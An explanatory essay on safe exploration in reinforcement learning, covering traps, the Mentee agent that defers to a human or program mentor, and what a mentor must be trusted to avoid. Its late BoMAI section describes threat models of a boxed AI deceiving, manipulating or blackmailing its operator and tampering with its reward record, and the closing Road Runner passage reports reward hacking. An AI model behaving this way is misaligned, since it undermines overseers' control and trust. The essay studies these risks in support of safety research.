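# Choosing a mentor for safe exploration: human experts or existing agents trusted for a task

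## Why would a learner need someone else to do its exploring?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner or agent, learns how to act by trial and error. It tries an action, receives a number that measures how well things went, and adjusts what it does next. Safe exploration is the study of how an agent can learn this way when some trials can cause lasting harm, as when it flies an aircraft or operates on a patient. One approach is to let a mentor choose the actions in unfamiliar situations while the learner watches and learns from the results. The mentor can be a human expert or an existing program that people trust to do the task.

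### Trial and error when errors are cheap

At each time step the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, usually a number between 0 and 1. The record of all this so far is the history. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history, and its value is the reward the agent can expect from that point on, with distant rewards counting for less. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, write the value at step t as

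V = (1/Γ_t) · E[γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + γ_{t+2} r_{t+2} + …]

Here r_t is the reward at step t, E is the expected value, the weights γ discount later rewards, and Γ_t is the sum of the weights from step t onwards. Dividing by Γ_t keeps the value between 0 and 1, so a value of 1 means the highest possible reward at every step forever.

In a simple example, an agent can press either of two buttons. One gives a reward of 1 two-thirds of the time, and the other gives it one-third of the time, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Suppose it presses each once, loses on the good button and wins on the poor one, which happens one time in nine. If it then acts only on what it has seen so far (exploitation), it may keep pressing the poor button for a long time. To learn more, it has to press the other button again (exploration), even though its results so far suggest that it will earn less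 for the moment. The agent risks only a few points by exploring here, and it can always make them up later.

Much of the theory assumes that the agent can undo any mistake, a property called ergodicity. Cohen and colleagues use the term for environments in which the agent can get from every state to every other state if it acts suitably. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter textbook definition, under which every fixed policy must keep the agent circulating through a single connected set of states.

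Baumann and colleagues also show how misleading this can be. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery, minus one point for each time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but runs through a crowd, where on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns more per trip, about 89 points on average against 80. But a robot that always takes it completes 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed, so its expected lifetime earnings are at most about 8,900 points, while a robot on the safe route can keep earning 80 points a trip without limit.

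### Traps

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) defines a trap as a state that, once the agent reaches it, makes regret grow in proportion to time. Regret is the reward lost compared with the best possible policy. Her example has two states and two actions. In the starting state, action a gives a reward of 1 every time. Action b takes the agent to the second state, where the reward is 0 forever, whatever the agent does. A second environment is identical except that a and b are swapped.

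A learner can't tell the two environments apart before its first move. If it picks a with probability p, it falls into the trap with probability 1 − p in the original environment and with probability p in its twin. At least one of these probabilities is a half or more, so over T steps the learner loses about T/2 or more on average in one of the two environments. A better algorithm doesn't help, because it would have no more information before the first move. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The agent can't neglect an untried action, since it may lead to paradise, but it can't safely try the action either, since it may lead to a trap.

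Many common learning algorithms take a random action every so often to keep learning, and Kosoy points out that such learners eventually enter every trap they encounter. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) write the chance that an agent has avoided every trap after t steps as the product (1 − ε_0)(1 − ε_1)…(1 − ε_{t−1}), where each ε is the risk of falling into a trap at that step. If the risk never drops below some fixed positive number, the product shrinks toward zero as t grows. With a risk of one in a thousand per step, the chance is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than one in 20,000 after 10,000.

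Researchers usually avoid the problem with resets, in which somebody puts the agent back at the start after each episode. Shaik and Venkataraman measured the effect of resets. In one of their simulations, a robot arm learned to reposition objects on a table, and objects that fell off the edge were out of reach. As the researchers moved the targets closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with the arm permanently stuck in this way rose from 0.10 to 0.95 without resets and stayed at zero with them. The share was also zero in a version with a shelf that caught falling objects, but this was almost guaranteed, since objects on the shelf were within reach and didn't count as lost. In a simpler navigation task, algorithms designed for safety or for learning without resets also got stuck as the task's trap grew.

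These are simulators, with traps that the researchers put there on purpose. Still, an aircraft or a patient comes with no reset at all.

### What a guarantee of optimality costs

Cohen and colleagues prove that, for a large class of agents, even a more careful agent cannot explore just enough to find the best policy and then stop.

The class is that of asymptotically optimal agents. In any environment whose probabilities a computer could in principle calculate, the value of such an agent's policy converges to the best value attainable from the agent's current position. This is the strong version; in the weak version, the gap vanishes only on average over time. The standard is lenient because it compares the agent only with what is still attainable. An agent in a trap meets it easily, since no policy does any better from there. Plaut and colleagues object to the standard because an agent that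 has entered Hell counts as a success.

Even so, the guarantee is dangerous for the agent. Assume that in the true environment no course of action yields near-maximal reward for ever, a condition that Cohen and colleagues name "No Heaven". With probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will then either see any given event happen or reach a time after which the event is inaccessible, meaning that there is no longer a recurring, recognisable situation from which some computable course of action would have at least a fixed chance of causing it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or permanently loses the ability to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. The term would not suit a chess program, but a person or an autopilot that has no means of destroying itself has lost many other abilities too. Cohen and colleagues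 mention that psychiatric hospitals worry about pens. The result is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, because opportunities for destruction may still arise, but not with any lasting frequency.

The proof rests on the "Try Everything" lemma. Suppose the agent tries some sequence of actions in some recurring situation nine times and never again. We can construct a second environment that behaves just like the real one until the tenth try, then gives the maximum reward forever. This environment is contrived, but a computer could simulate it, so the guarantee covers it. Since the agent never makes the tenth try, it observes and does the same things in both environments. In the contrived one, it therefore repeatedly passes up a value of 1 for a value that, by the No Heaven assumption, stays short of 1. This contradicts the guarantee. The same argument works for any number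 in place of nine, so the agent must try every such sequence infinitely often. If one of those sequences has at least an ε chance of destroying it, the agent's chance of surviving n separate tries is at most (1 − ε)^n, which goes to zero as n grows.

Exploration may lead a machine to disaster quickly in practice, although the theorem sets no time limit and allows for this to happen long after the machine's useful life. Cohen and colleagues ran three asymptotically optimal agents from the literature on a ten-by-ten grid in which each cell had a one-in-five chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. All three fell into a trap while exploring, within the length of an ordinary experiment. The grid was a toy environment, and the agents could plan only six moves ahead.

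A more serious doubt concerns the requirement that the agent succeed in every computable environment. In the LessWrong thread *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, a commenter objected that this includes worlds where the laws of physics change tomorrow, which nobody needs to prepare for. One of the paper's authors agreed that people can be pretty sure about physics, but replied that more realistic kinds of uncertainty leave the same choice between forgoing knowledge and risking destruction. That seems right, since the agent in the two-action example faces this choice under ordinary physics, because it doesn't yet know what its actions do. But the theorem applies only to agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance, so it doesn't cover a learner with solid prior knowledge.

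### Could the learner manage alone?

Two objections in the same thread go further and question whether the learner needs a mentor at all.

Wei Dai asked why the paper recommended more research on the "parenting" of artificial agents instead of a different standard, Bayes-optimality. A Bayes-optimal agent starts with a prior, which gives a probability for each environment it might be in. It updates these probabilities as it goes and takes the action with the highest expected value. The best-known example is AIXI, a theoretical agent whose prior covers all computable environments. AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal, and it may stop exploring for good once it expects further tests to lose more reward than they gain.

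Cohen and colleagues work through a small case. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to that change never happening. It discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 per step. Testing action 1 once at the very start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875, because there is a one-in-four chance that the change has already happened. But if the agent tests action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing, its probability that the change never happens rises to 102/103. A further test is then worth at most about 0.455, less than the 0.5 it gets by taking action 0, so it never tests again, even if action 1 would start giving 1 at step 5,000.

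So exploration can stop, and the agent may be safer as a result. The author replied to Dai that how much a Bayesian agent explores and learns depends entirely on its prior, and that almost any policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior. Bayes-optimality balances learning against survival more sensibly than asymptotic optimality does, but it doesn't guarantee the right balance. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, also say that the prior determines whether AIXI avoids traps or heads into them. In Kosoy's example with two actions, a Bayes-optimal learner takes whichever action its prior favours, and if that is the wrong one, it is in the trap after a single step. To be safe, it needs a prior that is right about where the traps are. Somebody has to supply that knowledge, and a mentor is one way to do it. The author also noted that Bayes-optimality can be combined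 with parenting, since the child in the simplest version of parenting is a Bayes-optimal agent.

The other objection came from Rohin Shah, in comments drafted for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. He agreed that a learner that must never violate a safety constraint needs a mentor who already satisfies it. But he thought some exploration is clearly safe. Once a learner has a good model of the world, it can explore where it is unsure how much reward it will get but confident that nothing will go permanently wrong. For example, when he tries a new food, he may not like it, but he is quite sure it won't kill him.

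This seems the better of the two objections, and later work partly supports it. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study a learner with no mentor. In each round it can either abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit to a policy it already has, which earns at most 1 but may cause a catastrophic loss. They assume that the policy does well on familiar inputs and that similar inputs give similar rewards. The learner can then gradually try the policy on less familiar inputs, and if the inputs keep coming from one fixed distribution, its average regret per round goes to zero. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee this when every input is far from the familiar ones, in which case the learner can only abstain forever. Their bound also worsens exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so it is most useful for simple problems.

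Abstaining has to be safe, too. A pilot halfway through a landing has no such option.

A learner also has to acquire a good model in the first place, which can be dangerous. Shaik and Venkataraman tested a learner that plans with a learned model of the world. Its final policy crossed the danger zone quickly and never got caught, but while exploring, the learner fell into the trap, more often as the trap grew. Similarly, Shah can be confident about food because other people ate it first. His objection shows that a learner can do without a mentor near what it already knows well, but it doesn't remove the need for one in the early stages or in truly unfamiliar situations.

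### The two candidates

When a commenter asked what guarantee could replace asymptotic optimality without defaulting to maximising expected utility, the paper's author could suggest only that the agent do at least as well as a mentor. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an agent named Mentee, which hands its exploration to a mentor less and less often as it learns. They avoid the word "expert" because the proof doesn't require the mentor to be anywhere near optimal. They do require a mentor that can be trusted not to cause whatever disaster people fear from reckless exploration.

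For some tasks, the obvious mentor is a human expert, such as a pilot for flying or a surgeon for surgery. Experts have learned over years what not to do, and much of that knowledge is hard to write down as formal rules. But Cohen and colleagues treat the mentor's time as a scarce resource, and Liaw and Plaut doubt that every deployed system can have a human supervisor as the number of such systems grows.

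The paper devotes one sentence to the alternative of using an existing agent as the mentor. If there are existing agents "which we trust are safe (in some task-specific sense)", though perhaps not very good, one of them could be the mentor, and the learner could come to outperform it without exploring on its own initiative. Six years later, Ebtekar and Cohen still allow for either human operators who can take over when needed or trusted AI policies. The mentor in the earlier paper's experiment was a program that knew where the traps on the grid were, avoided them, and otherwise moved at random.

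## How can a learner explore through a mentor and gradually stop needing one?

Mentee never takes an action purely to gather information. When there is something to learn, the mentor chooses the action and Mentee observes the result. The LessWrong post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, by a co-author of the paper, describes the attitude behind this design, which is that exploration isn't safe and should be left to "a person or some trusted entity".

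Deciding when to defer is difficult. A learner that always defers will match the mentor but never do better, and it will take up the mentor's time forever. But it may miss something important if it stops deferring too soon. Deferring less and less often on a fixed schedule is not enough to prevent this. Suppose the learner defers at step t with probability 1/t, and some feature of the environment is visible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The chances of deferring at those steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to 1, so on average the learner will have the mentor's help on just one such occasion. Cohen and colleagues reject fixed schedules because of rare events like these. In their design, the probability of deferring depends on how much the learner expects to learn from it.

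### What Mentee does at each step

Mentee starts with two sets of beliefs. It assigns a prior probability w(ν) to each environment ν it might be in, and the candidates include every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. It also assigns a prior probability w(π) to each policy π that the mentor might be following. The mentor's actual policy must be among these. From then on, each time step goes as follows:

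1. Mentee calculates a deferral probability, β, from the history so far.
2. With probability β it defers, and the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise Mentee takes the action that maximises its expected reward, given its current beliefs.
3. The environment returns an observation and a reward.
4. Mentee updates its beliefs about the environment. If the mentor chose the action, Mentee also updates its beliefs about the mentor.

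Both updates follow Bayes' rule:

w(ν | h) ∝ w(ν) · ∏ ν(o_k, r_k | h_<k, a_k), multiplying over all past steps k

w(π | h) ∝ w(π) · ∏ π(a_k | h_<k), multiplying over past deferrals only

Here h is the whole history, h_<k is the history before step k, and a_k, o_k and r_k are the action, observation and reward at step k. The sign ∝ means Mentee rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Mentee raises the probability of environments that made the actual observations and rewards likely, and of policies that made the mentor's actual choices likely. Mentee's own actions carry no information about the mentor, so they don't affect its beliefs about the mentor's policy.

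In the paper's experiment, the learner moves around a grid and assumes that, in each cell, the mentor picks at random from some fixed set of directions. With four directions there are 15 possible sets, from "up" alone to all four, and each starts with a probability of 1/15. Suppose the mentor moves up the first time it leaves a certain cell. The probabilities of the seven sets without "up" drop to zero. The set with only "up" rises from 1/15 to 4/15 because it made the move certain. The set with all four directions stays at 1/15 because it gave the move a one-in-four chance, the same as the learner's overall estimate beforehand.

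Mentee treats its beliefs about the mentor and its beliefs about the environment as independent, so it learns about the environment only from what happens after an action. If the mentor always walks around a certain cell, Mentee learns that the mentor doesn't go there, but it doesn't infer that the cell is dangerous.

### How Mentee decides when to defer

Mentee measures what it has learned by how far its beliefs have moved. If h is the history before a series of deferrals and h′ is what happened during them, the information gain is

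IG(h′ | h) = Σ_ν Σ_π w(ν, π | h h′) · log [ w(ν, π | h h′) / w(ν, π | h) ]

where w(ν, π | h) is the probability of ν multiplied by the probability of π. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new beliefs and the old ones. It is zero if the beliefs haven't changed, and it grows as they move apart. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. In the grid example, the mentor's single move up gives Mentee about 1.04 bits of information about the mentor's policy.

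Mentee has to decide whether to defer before it sees the outcome, so it uses the expected gain from m consecutive steps of mentoring. This is an average over what the mentor might do and what might follow, weighted by Mentee's current beliefs about both. An action that Mentee is certain the mentor would never take adds nothing to this average, however informative it might be.

Mentee is modelled on an agent called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, designed Inq to set out on whichever m-step "expedition" it expects to learn the most from. They proved that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal, so the destruction-or-incapacitation theorem applies to it. Mentee decides when to explore in almost the same way as Inq, and the main difference is that Mentee's mentor does the exploring.

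The deferral probability at step t is

β = Σ_m Σ_k [1 / (m²(m+1))] · min{1, (η/m) · V_{m,k}}

The symbols have these meanings:

- m is the length of a stretch of mentoring, and the first sum runs over m = 1, 2, 3 and so on.
- k is the number of steps since Mentee considered starting that stretch. It runs from 0 to m − 1, or to t if that is smaller.
- V_{m,k} is the information Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from the next m steps of mentoring.
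- η is a constant that the designer chooses. A larger η makes Mentee defer more.

The weights 1/(m²(m+1)) add up to 1 over all values of m and k, and the "min" keeps each term from exceeding its weight, so β can't exceed 1. For example, if η is 0.1 and Mentee has long expected one bit per step from mentoring of any length, β is 0.1. If it has long expected a hundredth of a bit per step instead, β is 0.001.

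The formula includes long stretches because some things can be learned only after many steps in a row. The mentor may need ten moves to reach a distant part of the grid, and Mentee may learn little from the first nine. Mentee makes a fresh random draw at every step instead of committing to ten deferrals, but the formula keeps the calculation from the start of the stretch, so Mentee retains some chance of completing it. In the 2019 paper, Cohen and colleagues explain that Inq doesn't commit to whole expeditions either, because its value would plummet repeatedly as it got caught up in long ones.

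On all other steps, Mentee follows the policy π* with the highest expected value, averaged over all environments according to their current probabilities. AIXI does the same calculation. If π^h is the mentor's policy (the h stands for "human"), Mentee's overall policy is

π^M = β · π^h + (1 − β) · π*

Mentee doesn't need to know π^h to follow this formula, since it can just ask the mentor.

### Why there is less and less to learn

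Cohen and colleagues illustrate the falling information gain with a two-armed bandit, the standard name for a choice like the one between two buttons in the previous section. At first the learner considers every probability of winning between 0 and 1 equally likely for each button. After a wins and b losses on a button, its belief about that button is a Beta(a+1, b+1) distribution, a curve that peaks at the observed share of wins and narrows with more presses.

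If the n presses so far have produced equally many wins and losses, the expected gain from one more press is

ln 2 − [ 1/(n/2 + 2) + … + 1/(n + 2) ]

where the denominators go up in steps of 1. The result is in natural units, and dividing it by ln 2 gives bits. The first press has an expected gain of 0.28 bits. After 10 presses the gain from another is 0.058 bits, after 100 presses it is 0.0070, and after 1,000 it is 0.00072. So the gain falls roughly as 1/n, and ten times as many presses leave about a tenth as much to learn from the next one. It makes no difference who pressed the button, because Mentee updates its beliefs about the environment after its own actions too.

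The gains in the example shrink as 1/n, but they still add up to an unlimited total if the presses go on forever, because the learner can always pin down the chance of winning to one more decimal place. Cohen and colleagues rule this out for Mentee by requiring its priors to have finite entropy. Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain the learner is at the start, and therefore how much it can expect to learn in total. In the grid experiment, for example, the prior over the mentor's policy covers 100 cells with 15 equally likely sets of directions each, which makes about 391 bits. When there are infinitely many possible environments, the designer has to make sure that the entropy is finite. The 2019 paper does this for Inq by making an environment's prior probability fall slightly faster than usual with the length of the shortest program that computes it.

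### The two theorems

Cohen and colleagues prove two results about Mentee. Both hold with probability 1 and assume that the learner has a bounded horizon, meaning it doesn't become increasingly far-sighted over time. For any small fraction ε, there must be a fixed number of steps m such that rewards more than m steps away always make up less than ε of the total weight. Ordinary discounting satisfies this condition. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, rewards beyond the next 459 steps have less than 1% of the weight.

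The limited-exploration theorem is

β → 0 as t → ∞

so the learner defers less and less. The theorem leaves open whether it ever stops deferring altogether.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that for some length m, the term in β for starting an m-step stretch exceeded some fixed ε infinitely often. Each time, the expected information gain from the stretch would exceed some fixed positive amount, because the term is at most a constant times that gain. Mentee would also have at least an ε^m chance of deferring for all m steps. For a three-step stretch and an ε of 0.01, that is one in a million, but even a chance that small of learning a fixed amount, repeated infinitely often, gives an infinite expected gain. Mentee's total expected gain can't exceed the entropy of its prior, which is finite, so every term must go to zero. Their sum then goes to zero as well, because all stretches longer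 than 99 steps together contribute at most 1/100 to β, and longer cutoffs make this contribution as small as needed.

The mentor-level theorem is about reward:

lim inf [ V^M(h_<t) − V^h(h_<t) ] ≥ 0 as t → ∞

V^M(h_<t) is the true value of Mentee's policy after the history h_<t, and V^h(h_<t) is the value the mentor's policy would have if it took over at that point. For any margin, however small, there comes a time after which Mentee never falls short of the mentor by more than that margin. The theorem doesn't limit how far Mentee can outperform the mentor.

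The proof depends on Mentee's predictions becoming accurate. Mentee learns to predict the results of its own policy because it keeps observing them, a well-known property of Bayesian learners. It also learns to predict what would happen under the mentor's policy, even though it defers less and less. If those predictions stayed wrong by some fixed amount, Mentee could still gain information by deferring, and β wouldn't go to zero. This step also requires that the probability Mentee assigns to the true environment and the true mentor policy never approaches zero as evidence accumulates. Cohen and colleagues proved this for the environment in the 2019 paper.

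Because the horizon is bounded, Mentee only needs to predict a limited stretch of the future accurately to estimate value accurately. It follows the policy with the highest estimated value, so it never estimates its own policy's value as lower than the mentor's. If both estimates are within 0.01 of the true values, Mentee can't fall short of the mentor by more than 0.02, and this limit approaches zero as the estimates improve.

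Cohen and colleagues present their contribution as an existence proof that a learner can achieve both results, even in an environment that may never repeat a situation. Either result alone would be trivial, since a learner could reach the mentor's level by always deferring or get a β of zero by never deferring.

### What the theorems don't guarantee

The mentor controls only the exploratory steps. On every other step, Mentee acts on its own beliefs, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it may generalise badly and destroy itself while trying to earn reward. This limitation is more serious than the word "exploitation" suggests, because Mentee does the same calculation as AIXI on these steps. It will therefore try an unfamiliar action on its own whenever it expects to gain more reward from the test than it loses. The Bayesian agent in the previous section did this when it tested action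 1 at the start.

Mentee can even make a fatal mistake on its first move. It has no earlier calculations to use then, so only the terms with k = 0 exist, and their weights add up to about 0.64. There is at least a one-in-three chance that Mentee makes the first move without the mentor, however large η is. In Kosoy's example, where one of two actions leads to a trap and the learner can't tell which, Mentee would be guessing. A designer could avoid this by letting the mentor choose every action for some time at the start. This wouldn't affect either theorem, since both are about the long run, but it would only help with situations that came up during that time.

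The mentor could also watch the learner and block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues would prefer this to their own design if the mentor could recognise every risky action as it came up, because it interferes less with a learner that is otherwise doing well. They doubt a mentor always can. In a complex environment, a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it would never think to try it, and may not see the danger when the learner tries it.

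Another limitation is that the mentor-level theorem does nothing to keep Mentee out of traps. Like asymptotic optimality, it concerns only the reward that can still be earned from the learner's present position, so Mentee can satisfy it from inside a trap where the mentor would do no better. The protection against traps comes from the mentor's good sense when Mentee defers and from Mentee's own beliefs the rest of the time.

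Later work on other algorithms addresses this question directly. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) describes a learner scored by its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, including while it is learning. The aim is for this chance to approach the mentor's while the rate of queries goes to zero. Plaut and colleagues extend the approach to learners that must also earn reward.

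The theorems also don't indicate how long any of this takes. The proof does contain a bound on how much Mentee defers. The expected total, over all time, of the square of the term for a single step of mentoring is at most

η · (entropy of the prior) / (2 · w(truth))

where w(truth) is the prior probability that Mentee gave to the actual environment and the actual mentor policy together. The bound is finite, but it can be enormous. In the grid experiment there were 15^100 candidate policies for the mentor, all equally likely, and the bound comes out above 10^118. The experiment itself went far better than that, so the bound is of no use for predicting how much of a mentor's time a real learner would need.

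The full version of Mentee cannot be run, because it considers every computable environment. The paper includes pseudocode for an approximation that looks only a limited number of steps ahead and leaves out candidates with very little prior probability. In his doctoral thesis, *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Catt (2022) lists as an open problem how far the full version is from being computable. He suggests that it may be even less computable than AIXI, depending on which mentor policies it has to consider.

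### The gridworld experiment

Cohen and colleagues tested a simplified version of Mentee on the ten-by-ten grid from the previous section, where each cell had a one-in-five chance of holding a trap. The grid also had walls and reward dispensers. Dispensers were as common as traps but at least five moves from the start, and entering a dispenser's cell gave the agent a reward of 1 with probability 0.75.

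Mentee competed with its mentor, the program that avoided traps and otherwise moved at random, and with the three asymptotically optimal agents, which had to explore for themselves:

- Inq explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn.
- BayesExp explores in bursts, whenever the information it expects to gain is above a threshold that falls over time.
- The Thompson sampling agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that were the true one, and then picks again.

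All the agents started with the same beliefs about the grid, under which each cell was equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. Computing the best plan exactly would have taken too long, so the agents estimated it from 1,200 short simulated futures per decision. The discount factor was 0.99 and η was 0.1. Cohen and colleagues averaged the results over 20 runs with one random seed and report similar results with several other seeds.

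Mentee earned a higher average reward than all three other agents, which explored until they fell into traps. The traps seem to have caused the difference, since the same three agents performed about equally well when Cohen and colleagues ran them on a grid of the same size without traps in the 2019 paper.

Mentee also collected more reward than its mentor. The mentor did not seek reward and would wander into a dispenser's cell and out again. Once Mentee had seen a dispenser give reward, it could go back there and stay. It deferred to the mentor on about one in 15 steps (a fraction of 0.067 ± 0.025), and Cohen and colleagues note that this fraction fell only slowly. Deferring reduced Mentee's reward somewhat, because the mentor would lead it away from a dispenser and Mentee's approximate planning made it slow to return.

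The experiment was an easy test of what Mentee does when it acts alone. Mentee started with a one-in-four probability that any unvisited cell was a trap, which would make it lose 30 points per step forever. The best thing it could find there was a dispenser, which gives 0.75 per step on average. Given those probabilities, an agent that only maximizes reward has a strong reason to stay on cells that the mentor has already shown to be safe. A learner that underestimated the number of traps, or didn't account for them at all, might have walked into one while looking for a dispenser. Cohen and colleagues tried values of η from 0.01 to 10,000, but they don't report any runs in which the learner's beliefs about traps were badly wrong.

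The mentor was close to ideal as well, at least in safety. It had the location of every trap, and its policy never changed. That policy was among Mentee's 15^100 candidates, as the theorems require, because the mentor chose at random from a fixed set of safe directions in each cell. No human took part, so the experiment is evidence about a safe but weak existing agent. A program can easily answer a request every 15 steps, but if the learner acts several times a second, a human mentor would have to make a decision every few seconds.

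## Which failures must the mentor be trusted to avoid?

The mentor in the grid experiment was a program that knew where every trap was, and only the traps could do lasting harm. Real tasks can go wrong in many ways, and a mentor who reliably avoids one kind of failure may be useless against another. Cohen and colleagues therefore choose a mentor by first considering which failures people fear most, and suggest a pilot for flying and a surgeon for surgery.

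A mentor can avoid the failures that people fear without being good at the task. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) separates catastrophic actions, which the person overseeing a learner would find unacceptable under any circumstances, from actions that are merely poor. A self-driving car may drive slowly while it learns, but it must not hit a pedestrian even on its first day. A mentor who drives slowly is also acceptable, because driving slowly is merely poor. The mentor's other requirements depend on how the harm comes about.

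### Sudden damage and slow damage

The easiest failures to prevent are sudden ones that a watcher can see coming. Saunders and colleagues call them "locally avoidable" because a last-moment correction is enough. In one of their experiments, they made the bottom of the screen in the video game Pong a forbidden zone. The person watching only had to notice when the learner's paddle was about to enter the zone and move it up, which takes no skill at Pong.

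To prevent sudden damage, a mentor needs quick and reliable reactions more than deep expertise. Saunders and colleagues assume that a human needs at least a tenth of a second to judge each observation. In the Pong experiment the average was 0.8 seconds, so they had to slow the game down, which isn't possible with a falling aircraft. An existing program may well be better than a person at reacting this quickly and reliably.

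Losing a point in Pong is a different kind of failure, because it is often too late to reach the ball when it is about to pass the paddle. The decisive mistake in those cases came hundreds of frames earlier. To prevent it, a mentor must understand the game much better, well enough to predict where play is heading.

Damage can also build up without any decisive mistake. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) gives an example of how a mentor who checks one action at a time could miss this. The mentor in the example chooses heads or tails at each step by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 1/2, so the learner comes to choose heads more than half the time. The mentor might have made any one of these choices, so checking them one at a time finds nothing wrong. But an observer who keeps count and compares a fair coin with a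 slightly biased one will eventually be 99% sure that the coin isn't fair.

The bias is harmless in this example, and it earns the learner more reward. But if each choice of heads also wore out a machine a little, the mentor would have to keep a running total and know how much wear the machine could take.

### Harm outside the mentor's speciality

Saunders and colleagues mention two systems that did harm without physically endangering anyone. Microsoft's chatbot Tay reproduced thousands of offensive tweets before the company took it down, and Facebook's news algorithms gave a platform to false stories during the 2016 US election. The researchers argue that real-time monitoring by human operators could have prevented both outcomes.

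This is plausible for Tay, since almost anyone can recognise an offensive tweet, but less plausible for Facebook. An editor who is excellent at choosing stories people want to read may know little about disinformation, and a false story can look much like any other popular story. A mentor for Facebook has to understand politics as well as news feeds.

Saunders and colleagues' method can't make up for a gap in the mentor's knowledge. The overseer decides what counts as a catastrophe, so if the overseer doesn't know that an action is harmful, nobody blocks it.

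### Handover

A mentor earns a good record in situations that result from the mentor's own choices. A careful pilot may have thousands of safe hours partly because she never flies low and slow towards a mountain. If a learner does this and then defers to her, she must take over in a situation she would never have entered, perhaps with only seconds to understand it. Her record is weak evidence of how well she will cope with this handover.

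The mentor-level theorem doesn't help, since it covers only performance from the present moment on. If the pilot can't save the aircraft, Mentee can crash it and still match her performance.

Mentee's design also makes handovers frequent in both directions. Mentee decides at every step whether to defer, so the mentor may control only one step before Mentee takes over again. This did no harm on the grid, where stepping onto a cell without a trap is safe whatever happens next. But some actions, such as stepping into the road to cross it, are safe only if whoever starts them also finishes them. The mentor would therefore have to choose actions that stay safe even if Mentee makes the next move.

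One remedy is to let the mentor act for longer. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a learner that acts in episodes. Either BoMAI or a human mentor chooses all the actions in an episode, so the mentor never takes over partway through. But the environment isn't reset between episodes, so the mentor still starts with whatever changes BoMAI made in earlier ones.

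The mentor therefore needs practice at recovering from trouble, preferably the kind learners cause. Even this practice helps only if the task allows a safe recovery.

### A learner that influences people

A learner may also find that it can earn reward by influencing people instead of doing its task. BoMAI's setup is designed with this danger in mind. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text on a screen, types a reply and enters a reward. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and BoMAI gets zero reward for all the remaining steps. The mentor is a different person, who chooses BoMAI's outputs during the exploratory episodes.

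BoMAI maximises only the reward of the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the episode's rewards are already fixed. So seizing power outside the room wouldn't increase the reward it maximises.

There is still a loophole, because the computer keeps a record of the rewards in its memory. An advanced learner might consider tricking the operator into starting a process outside the room that later alters this record. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter try to close the loophole through BoMAI's prior, which gives a lower probability to any model of the world that needs a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. Keeping track of events outside the room takes extra memory, so BoMAI should come to favour models in which the outside world doesn't change until the episode is over. They prove that the probability of BoMAI eventually settling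 on harmless models approaches 1 as the penalty on memory increases. The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate harmful model needs more memory than a correct one.

The sealed room does not protect the operator from being misled, because BoMAI earns reward for answers that convince the operator. Correct answers earn more only if the operator can tell them from incorrect ones. BoMAI's inventors don't consider this dangerous, because people can find the errors later and send in better-informed operators, who can ask BoMAI for the best argument against its next proposal.

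They take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward. They reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. But they also accept that an operator might carry out BoMAI's plans without knowing it, and such an operator can't decide to do nothing.

BoMAI has less reason to influence its mentor than whoever gives its rewards, because the mentor acts only in other episodes, whose rewards don't count for BoMAI in the current one. This is a good argument for keeping mentoring and giving rewards separate. Whoever gives the rewards has to judge the work well and resist persuasion and threats, and a mentor who also gave rewards would be just as exposed to that pressure. An existing program isn't vulnerable to blackmail, but a learner may still find inputs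 that the program misjudges.

### Failures that nobody can list

Cohen and Hutter consider it infeasible for designers to define every bad outcome in a complex environment and program the learner to avoid them all. Even in a simple game like Road Runner, someone listing the dangers might easily leave out deliberate suicide. The player controls a bird that collects points while fleeing a coyote, and Saunders and colleagues describe how learners discover that they can score more by dying. If the bird dies at exactly the right moment, it repeats part of the first level, where an inexperienced player earns more points than on the second.

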